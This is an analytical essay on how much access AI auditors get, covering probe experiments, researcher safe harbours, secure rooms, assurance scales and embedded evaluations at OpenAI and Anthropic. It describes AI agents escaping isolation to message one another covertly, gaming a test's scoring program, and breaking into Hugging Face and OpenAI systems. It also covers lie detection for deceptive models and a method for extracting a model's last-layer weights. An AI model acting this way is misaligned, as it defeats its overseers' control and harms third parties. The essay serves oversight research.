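| How differently does the model treat two groups? | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10, unless the probe is small | Cuts the error by 0.02–0.10 |
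| Did the developer report the model's real response? | Raises AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Help up to about 100 per model, given access | Rarely helps beyond the smallest sizes |
| Is this reply a lie? | The first visible hidden layer adds 0.13 AUROC on average, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Add 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

The first task used 1,650 small classifiers. Each took five numbers about a person, one of which marked which of two groups the person belonged to, and answered yes or no. The auditor had to estimate the gap between the groups' average results. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. An auditor who tested the model on 50 men and 50 women and counted approvals would miss the true gap by about 0.08 on average, and would need four times as many applicants to halve that error.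 Seeing hidden layers does little to reduce this error, because it comes from chance in which 100 people the auditor tested. Access helped a little when the auditor had many queries but only a small probe.

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input that gets the opposite decision. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe scored 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" contains no information about the application that produced it. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still holds details of the input that later layers discard, so a mismatch with the query shows up there.

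This is the study's strongest result in favor of access, though it covers only one way of cheating. The probe checks whether the activations fit the query. If a developer ran the auditor's queries on a different, better-behaved model, the activations would still fit, and the probe would probably miss the substitution. An auditor would need some other assurance that the tested model is the one customers use.

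### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and had then judged whether simple statements were true or false. The probe's input included the statement and the reply but not the instruction.

Access mattered most here too, but nearly all of the gain came from the hidden layer nearest the output. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, while one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. A developer could supply activations from one layer through an API without handing over its weights, so this result supports grey-box access more than full white-box access.

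The black-box auditor in this comparison was weak. Its probe received only a compressed count of the words in the question and the answer, whereas a person could have looked up whether the statement was true. Some of the 0.13 gain from the hidden layer probably comes from a language model's activations representing meaning better than word counts do, and a capable language model reading the same transcripts might make up part of the difference. Goyal and colleagues accept the general point and describe their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with given resources.

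The benefit of full access also varied by model. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral's model was also the only one on which more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule based on experiments with Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral's model too little access.

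The researchers then tested the probes on three kinds of lie that they had not trained on. In the first, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from someone who has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. On the second kind, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models did no better than guessing.

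Additional transcripts slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lie whenever the probe could see hidden layers, and additional layers also lowered them for some kinds of lie. The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies without one. More detailed information would have let them learn those traces more exactly. This is discouraging for auditors of frontier models, who worry mainly about lies that nobody asked for and have few confirmed examples to train a probe on.

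A lie detector with a good score can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies has an AUROC of 0.90. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then among 100,000 replies it would catch 90 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 9,990 honest replies. Someone would have to check more than 100 flagged replies for each lie found.

### Matching the access to the question

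How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. An auditor measuring the gap between two groups gains more from thousands of extra queries than from a look at the hidden layers. Offering those queries is a real concession by the company, since usage limits can stop evaluators who test a public product from reaching statistically significant results, as Charnock and colleagues warn. An auditor measuring what a model could do if it were not holding back should ask for fine-tuning. The law and the agreements between companies and evaluators would do better to list the kinds of access needed for each purpose than to name one level for every audit.

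Goyal and colleagues hope that this will make negotiation easier, since a company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could offer more data or computing power instead. That seems right for fairness audits. But the exchange, which the company would be proposing, doesn't work when the question is whether the company is answering honestly, because at the lowest level of access the score stayed at 0.50 however many queries the auditor made.

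Two of the three tasks used classifiers far simpler than anything a frontier developer sells, and the third used lies told on instruction. In all three, a small network stood in for a human auditor, who can read documents, change strategy and follow up a suspicion. The highest level of access tested was to activations, so the study doesn't show what an auditor gains from training data or fine-tuning, or answer the question about weights and data that the hidden-objective game left open.

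Goyal and colleagues suggest that others apply their method to more tasks and larger models. Anyone who does this needs every level of access, including the highest, to measure what the lower levels lack. For a closed frontier model, only the developer, or outsiders it had already given that access, could run the experiment.

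## How outside researchers get access: terms of use, interfaces and secure rooms

Most people who test a closed model have no special agreement with its developer. They open an ordinary customer account and accept terms of service that usually forbid what a tester has to do. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help write a threatening letter has to ask it for one, and a policy that bans such requests applies equally to the researcher and to someone who plans to send the letter.

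### Testing under a customer's terms

In March 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often ruled out research of this kind, according to a post by eight researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company could sue anyone who broke its terms or close their account. Companies enforced the terms unevenly, explained little about their enforcement, and offered no formal appeal. Reid Southen, a concept artist, lost his Midjourney account while testing whether the image generator would reproduce frames from films.

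The paper behind the post, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), has 23 authors, including Southen. It describes how the risk of losing an account changes what people study. Researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. They choose milder topics, such as text instead of images, and show their findings to a few friends instead of publishing them. Someone planning fraud, meanwhile, has no reason to obey the terms. The evidence for the effect on researchers is informal conversation among the authors and their colleagues, so it gives little indication of how much research the terms have prevented.

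Some companies run access programmes for researchers but choose who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helps, and that applicants without contacts may hear nothing back, though they acknowledge that a backlog may partly explain this.

Testers whom a company invites get more access but give up some independence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, regardless of their results. In the contract excerpts it published, confidential information includes the contract's terms and anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model. One clause lets non-commercial researchers publish results from a publicly available version without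 approval. If OpenAI doesn't approve a report of a fault found before release, a tester relying on that clause may have to wait until the model is public and then find the fault again.

### The safe-harbour letter

Longpre and his co-authors published their paper with an open letter that made two requests, which DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes. The first was a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith research on safety, security and trustworthiness from legal action if the researcher followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second was fairer access, with independent reviewers assessing researchers' applications so that companies could not pick their own evaluators or suspend people who had kept to the rules. The paper calls protection from suspension a "technical safe harbour" and suggests that companies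 let trusted universities or non-profits authorise accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* reported that more than 300 people signed within about a week, including researchers, academics, journalists, lawyers and people in creative work. The total later passed 350.

The legal risk comes partly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bars people from getting around technical locks on copyrighted material. Researchers who look for ordinary security holes have some protection because the Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. That policy does not clearly cover testing a chatbot for racism. It also doesn't bind companies, and OpenAI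 tried to get part of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. The letter's supporters reply that the protection would depend on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for suspensions, because the company has to decide while the requests are still arriving, and a careful researcher's requests may look just like an attacker's. That is probably why the letter calls for a third party to review some researchers in advance.

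Companies have done little in response. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic had protections for security research but kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that by June 2024 several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

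Klyman and colleagues therefore asked Congress to write a safe harbour into law and to fund rewards for people who report unsafe behaviour in models that the Defense Department uses. They also supported an exemption from Section 1201, but warned that it would not be enough without changes to other laws. The Copyright Office rejected the exemption that October, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control of their accounts, not from the copyright statute. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still recommended safe harbours, provided that auditors follow best practice and someone remains liable for any harm.

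### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

A researcher who finds a fault also has to decide whom to tell. Many faults transfer between models, so a prompt that gets past one chatbot's refusals may work on others. Telling only one developer leaves the others exposed, but publishing the prompt lets attackers use it before developers can fix the fault.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which is based on a paper by 34 authors, proposes a reporting system much like the one used in software security. Researchers would fill in a standard form stating the system tested, the time of the test, the flaw, how to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For faults in a model's answers, the form would also state how often they occur, because dangerous advice in 150 of 200 attempts is a different finding from dangerous advice given once. A Disclosure Coordination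 Center would pass the report to the affected developers, the companies that build on their models, hosting services and government agencies, and to the public after a delay.

Longpre and Appel also ask developers to accept anonymous reports, promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and pay for reports of safety flaws. At the time, companies that paid rewards often limited them to security flaws, such as ways to break into accounts. A center would find it hard to decide how long to keep a flaw secret when one developer has fixed it and another has not. The scheme covers only flaws that a tester can find by using the product, so an auditor who needs activations, gradients or training data needs a different arrangement.

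### Running an auditor's methods on the developer's servers

A developer can let auditors learn much of what they could learn from the weights while keeping the weights on its own computers. For example, to train a lie detector on a model's activations, an auditor could write a program that asks the model 3,000 questions, records the activations at one layer, trains the detector and calculates its score. The developer would run the program on the server that holds the weights and return only the score. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access allows this for any method the auditor chooses.

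A small addition to an ordinary API, such as showing the probability of each possible next word, can help auditors a great deal. If a model answers "yes" to some question 30% of the time, an auditor who sees only the answers has to ask about 320 times to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. With the probabilities, the auditor can read the rate from a single reply.

In a proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors practise on a mock model before testing the real one. This reduces how often anyone accesses the real model, but it suits planned tests better than investigations. Auditors can reuse their methods on the real model, but a detector trained on the mock model's activations would be useless there because each model arranges its activations differently. An auditor who notices something odd in the real model's output also has to write another program and wait.

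How much an interface reveals about a model's weights depends on what it returns. If a model only multiplies its input by one secret weight, anyone who sends 3 and receives 6 can work out that the weight is 2. An interface that returned the gradient of the output with respect to the input would return the 2 directly. Large models are much harder to reconstruct because they pass the input through many layers, but the last layer is simple enough to attack.

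The last layer of a typical language model multiplies a fixed number of activations, say 4,000, by a table of weights to produce a score for each of perhaps 50,000 words. All 50,000 scores therefore depend on only 4,000 numbers. If an attacker collects full sets of scores for different prompts, every set after about the first 4,000 will be a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens gives the model's width, meaning the number of activations, and the attacker can work out the last layer's weights from the sets, apart from a choice of coordinates. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

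This leak is small. A table of 50,000 by 4,000 contains 200 million weights, less than 0.2% of a model with 120 billion. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to recover more of the weights, and cite research on recovering a model's internal parameters. A developer can limit the risk by returning summaries, capping and logging queries, and holding the auditor to a contract.

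Access through an interface also doesn't stop a developer from substituting a better-behaved model for the one it sells. Giving every version an arbitrary identifying number would make such a switch a clear breach of trust without disclosing anything about the model. The auditor would still need a way to check that the developer reported the number honestly.

### Secure rooms

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's site instead of sending it programs to run. They would use computers that the company supplies and monitors, with no outside network connection, and the company would check their notes for secrets before they leave. Charnock and colleagues add escorts and staff screening. Companies already use similar rooms in mergers, when a buyer has to examine a competitor's business before the sale is certain. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams" for this purpose,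 whose members see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

Nuclear inspection is a more demanding precedent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit plants, measure the nuclear material against the operator's records, and leave seals and cameras in place. Under "managed access" rules, a state can cover commercially sensitive equipment if it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. Financial auditors similarly read a company's ledgers and contracts in confidence and publish an opinion on its accounts.

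Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors have more settled standards to check against than AI auditors do. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and accountants have agreed rules on what counts as revenue. Access still doesn't guarantee a good audit. Arthur Andersen had access to Enron's books and approved them while earning large consulting fees from the company.

A secure room helps protect files, but it does little to stop an auditor from taking know-how to a rival. It also takes up the company's staff time and prevents auditors from bringing in their usual tools or asking outside colleagues for help. While in the room, they work only on machines that the company controls.

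### What evaluators need to keep from developers

Most proposals for secure access protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need protection too, and define the problem with sets. Let P be what one party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when neither of these overlaps is empty:

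P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M)

The owner may want to keep the model's weights and training data private, but the evaluator needs them. The owner might also see test questions that the evaluator wants to keep private while checking that the evaluator has kept to the agreed limits.

Test questions need protection because a developer who has seen them can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Some are also dangerous, such as weapons questions that government experts wrote using secret knowledge. The scoring method may need protection too. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests from steering wheel position, speed and other readings that matched the official test procedure, which suggests that the company relied on knowing the procedure in detail. An AI developer does not need such software to recognise an outside test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

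An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API reveals every question to the developer. Some developers promise to retain no data, and OpenAI says it offers this to outside testers where needed, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can verify such a promise. To avoid exposing their fully private questions, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set instead. The usual safeguards on deeper access make this problem worse, since a developer that inspects each of the evaluator's programs before running it sees the whole audit in advance.

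Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets, or hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other. The most developed example of such hardware is the secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not for sale. The trial ran a standard set of test questions and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. It shows that the idea works for a simple test, but gives little evidence about whether it would work for fine-tuning or searching a frontier model's activations.

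However, keeping evaluation methods secret limits the help developers can give evaluators. After the group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give most of that help by sharing more about the model. Secrecy matters most when evaluators plan to reuse a fixed set of questions, and much less when they are working with the developer to find and fix a particular weakness.

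### Two scales for describing access

When a company announces that outsiders have tested its model, readers need to know what those outsiders could see. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales for this. Charnock and colleagues' access levels (AL) describe what a developer gives an evaluator who is testing one model for dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues' AI assurance levels (AAL) describe how much confidence an audit justifies, and the higher levels cover the whole company.

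| Level | What the auditor gets | Time | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to versions with and without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, an outline of the training topics | At least 20 working days | A search for obvious dangers found none, or found these |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, word probabilities, filter responses, the company's test methods | At least 20 working days | The safeguards held, or failed, under targeted attack |
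| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, a detailed breakdown of the data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | The company's own results stand up, and the model's abilities probably go no further than this |
| AAL-1 | API access to several versions of one system, some internal information, a few interviews | Weeks to a few months | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
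| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, interviews across the company | Months | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its own release rules |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Years | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Continuous | The company is complying even if it has tried to cheat |

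The scales classify access differently. AAL-1 already includes the raw scores behind the model's choice of words, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. They also class fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box when it runs through the developer's interface, and call it white-box only when auditors can set the training rule themselves. This classification helps auditors because fine-tuning did the most to expose underperformance in the sandbagging game, and a company could allow it at AL2 without exposing the model's activations.

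The scales differ mainly in how they treat dishonesty. An AL3 evaluator sees a great deal but has to assume that the documents and the model are genuine. AAL-1 auditors also trust most of what the company tells them, and AAL-2 auditors could still miss a sophisticated fraud. From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor looks for what the company has left out. One method is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the power its declared projects use. If a company owns 100,000 chips and its records show what 70,000 were doing, the auditor asks about the other 30,000.

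Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and suggest early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both dependent on heavy investment.

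A correct audit finding can still mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Their example is an audit that clears a well-controlled flagship product but does not examine a riskier internal model. A finding can also go out of date when the company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Auditors writing an AAL-1 report should therefore name the version and settings they tested and make no claims about the rest of the company.

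Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though the match is their own interpretation. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail and treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, or of any developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. Evaluators who worked inside some companies later in 2026 had a different kind of access.

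### What government institutes have received

Government testers have had some of the deepest outside access, under voluntary agreements. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The US institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release that December. In 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

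Both companies described the later work in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, so they could see why a monitor had missed something. OpenAI turned off particular protections on request, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about weekly, and OpenAI acted on more than a dozen detailed reports. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later found two security holes in the released product, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

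Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which detect attempts to get past a model's refusals, on models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They could see the classifiers' scores, so they knew how close each attempt came to succeeding. They also received documents on the safeguards' design and the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. After the testers found one weakness, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that particular attack.

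This access was close to AL2 for the safeguards and went well beyond what an ordinary customer has. Neither company mentions giving the institutes activations, gradients or training data. The work also had a narrower purpose than an audit, since the testers were helping the companies strengthen particular defences, not judging whether to release a model.

Nearly all these details come from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms in a few sentences that it had in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. None of the three accounts lists anything the institutes asked for and did not get. The agreements were voluntary, so the companies could have refused.

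## Evaluators inside the companies and the dispute over their reports

Embedded evaluators work close to a developer's records and the people who made them, but the company still decides which records they see, which employees they may question and what they may publish. Outside evaluators usually had less access before. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked through an API. OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and written answers to a questionnaire. METR had signed the usual non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

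### Six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which take many steps on their own. It meant to keep each agent isolated, but they found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

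OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The plan was for two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but the three spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI invited them back in early August to clarify how it had assembled the data, and again in mid-August, when it supplied a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps. They therefore received their best evidence about ten days before they published. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

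The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the following days, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The limit also weakened the evidence about the period the researchers did study. By 19 July agents had administrator rights on computers that ran the message board, and the researchers' copy of the messages was made after that. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered or deleted any messages, but they had no transcripts from after 13 July and could not rule it out.

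The researchers had to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical was missing from the days between 26 June and 6 July, from which they saw a single transcript. They could check other points themselves because they had two records of the same events, the transcripts and the board. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If agents missing from the transcripts had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of those searches would have failed. The researchers concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many transcripts lacked short stretches. An evaluator with two overlapping records can notice omissions that would be invisible in a single set chosen by the company.

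Time was also limited. Reading all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts on site would have meant about 70 per person per day, and each was extremely long, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not notice their assistants lying but were not confident that they would have caught it. A rival company's model would have avoided the overlap, but using one would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to that company. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines might have been a compromise, though it would have been less capable.

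Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the unreleased research model that ran the other 95% or so of the attacking agents. A transcript shows what a model did on one occasion. To find out why, an investigator has to change one condition and run the model again. For example, perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs in OpenAI's test were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. An investigator who could run the same model could give it only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated.

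According to The Decoder, METR later said that a full inquiry into such an incident would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data to see how often similar incidents happened there, among other things. METR would also like the developer to run experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The Hugging Face researchers eventually had nearly complete transcripts and some conversations with staff.

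Even so, the researchers praised OpenAI for letting outsiders in during a crisis, when nothing obliged it to. They thanked its employees for answering questions while the company's own investigation was still under way, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, described the result as "not exactly a complete study". The researchers themselves listed most of the study's limitations and called their answers preliminary.

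### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. These descriptions are vague because employees differ in what they can access, but most can search for a document nobody has told them about or ask a colleague a question without getting approval first.

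Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

That month a group of evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Reuters reports that the evaluators ask for independent control of their findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. A company can retaliate simply by not inviting back evaluators whose report it dislikes. The evaluators also argue that nobody should evaluate a company from inside while doing other significant business with it.

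Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is hard to reconcile with that last demand. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

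A large consultancy can probably supply more people than a small non-profit, and companies pay their financial auditors too. The problem is that Accenture's other business with Anthropic gives it something to lose if its report is unwelcome, as Arthur Andersen's consulting fees did at Enron. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

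Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A non-profit whose reputation depends on access that others lack has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide it.

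### What OpenAI's assessors may see

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR and Apollo Research, which had tested its models before; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The table lists the main terms, from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and a safety case is a developer's written argument that a model is safe enough to use.

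| Assessor | Question | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developer's control, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
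| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December; a further assessment intended for early 2027 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts, safety cases | One report; OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run? | A first phase covering that run; a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement | Checkpoints, records of training and test attempts, and monitoring records from the run | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information and let the assessor disclose major redactions |
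| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show during training? | Ongoing work inside OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI argues that public reports by independent assessors give people a clearer view of how laboratories manage risk, and that inside access may reveal failures the company did not anticipate. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also connects the programme to a commitment it made in the White House accord of September. OpenAI's long list of what assessors may receive includes source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible, but each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree the particular study needs.

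Critics say the evaluators' access falls short of what Altman promised. "The assessors have very narrow scopes to their access," Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce, which had an incentive to present its own access favourably, wrote before the announcement that this access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI therefore does not seem to have delivered what Altman described.

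In October, METR proposed a more precise standard than Altman's phrase. It wrote that outsiders evaluating unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. It also proposed a broad survey of how a developer's agents misbehave, to work out the worst they could plausibly do. OpenAI agreed to a study of one training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less expansive than METR's proposal. It said METR's access would cover checkpoints and records from that run, but did not mention the training code.

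There is a reasonable case for starting with the largest run, because failures there may be the most serious, a small team cannot study everything at once, and METR will set its own priorities within the run. But a good result would reveal little about OpenAI's other models. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Even if the true number is much smaller, a careful assessor confined to one run could miss most of them. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example.

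Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be the most important omission. An outsider could learn a lot about how often a model deceives without learning whether managers delayed a release when their policy required it. Brundage and colleagues include that kind of check at the second of their assurance levels. Mowshowitz still considers all four assessors credible and their investigations worth having. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate he quotes, considers the investigations reasonable collaborations if they lead to wider ones.

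The four agreements also differ in purpose. Transluce and Apollo Research will mainly inform the public and can describe the conditions they worked under. Goodfire will mainly inform OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. That could make models safer, but it is closer to contract work than to an audit, so counting Goodfire among four independent assessors overstates the extent of outside scrutiny.

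### Whom they may question

Talking to staff can be the quickest way to learn which records to ask for. Several OpenAI researchers told the Hugging Face investigators that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another so readily, but following this up was outside the agreed questions.

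Under the November terms, assessors may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors appear to be able to interview employees, though OpenAI's descriptions suggest that interviews are planned for at least Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the list, which works when the assessor knows whom to ask for but does not help an engineer who wants to raise a problem without the company learning who did.

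Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read employees' messages on the company's internal Slack. These messages would show what staff worried about before they knew an outsider would ask. They also contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety, so a company has good reason to refuse unlimited access. Letting an assessor search agreed channels for agreed terms, much like controlled queries of training data, would answer much of that objection.

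Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or the team establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the team has access to the logs, it can check them and publish. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to attest, the team can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story. But it also makes the least documented problems, which evaluators most need staff to tell them about, the easiest for the company to keep out of a report.

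In October, according to Reuters, companies were also discussing whether their own employees should watch embedded teams to prevent leaks of intellectual property. Employees will probably tell evaluators less if a colleague is in the room.

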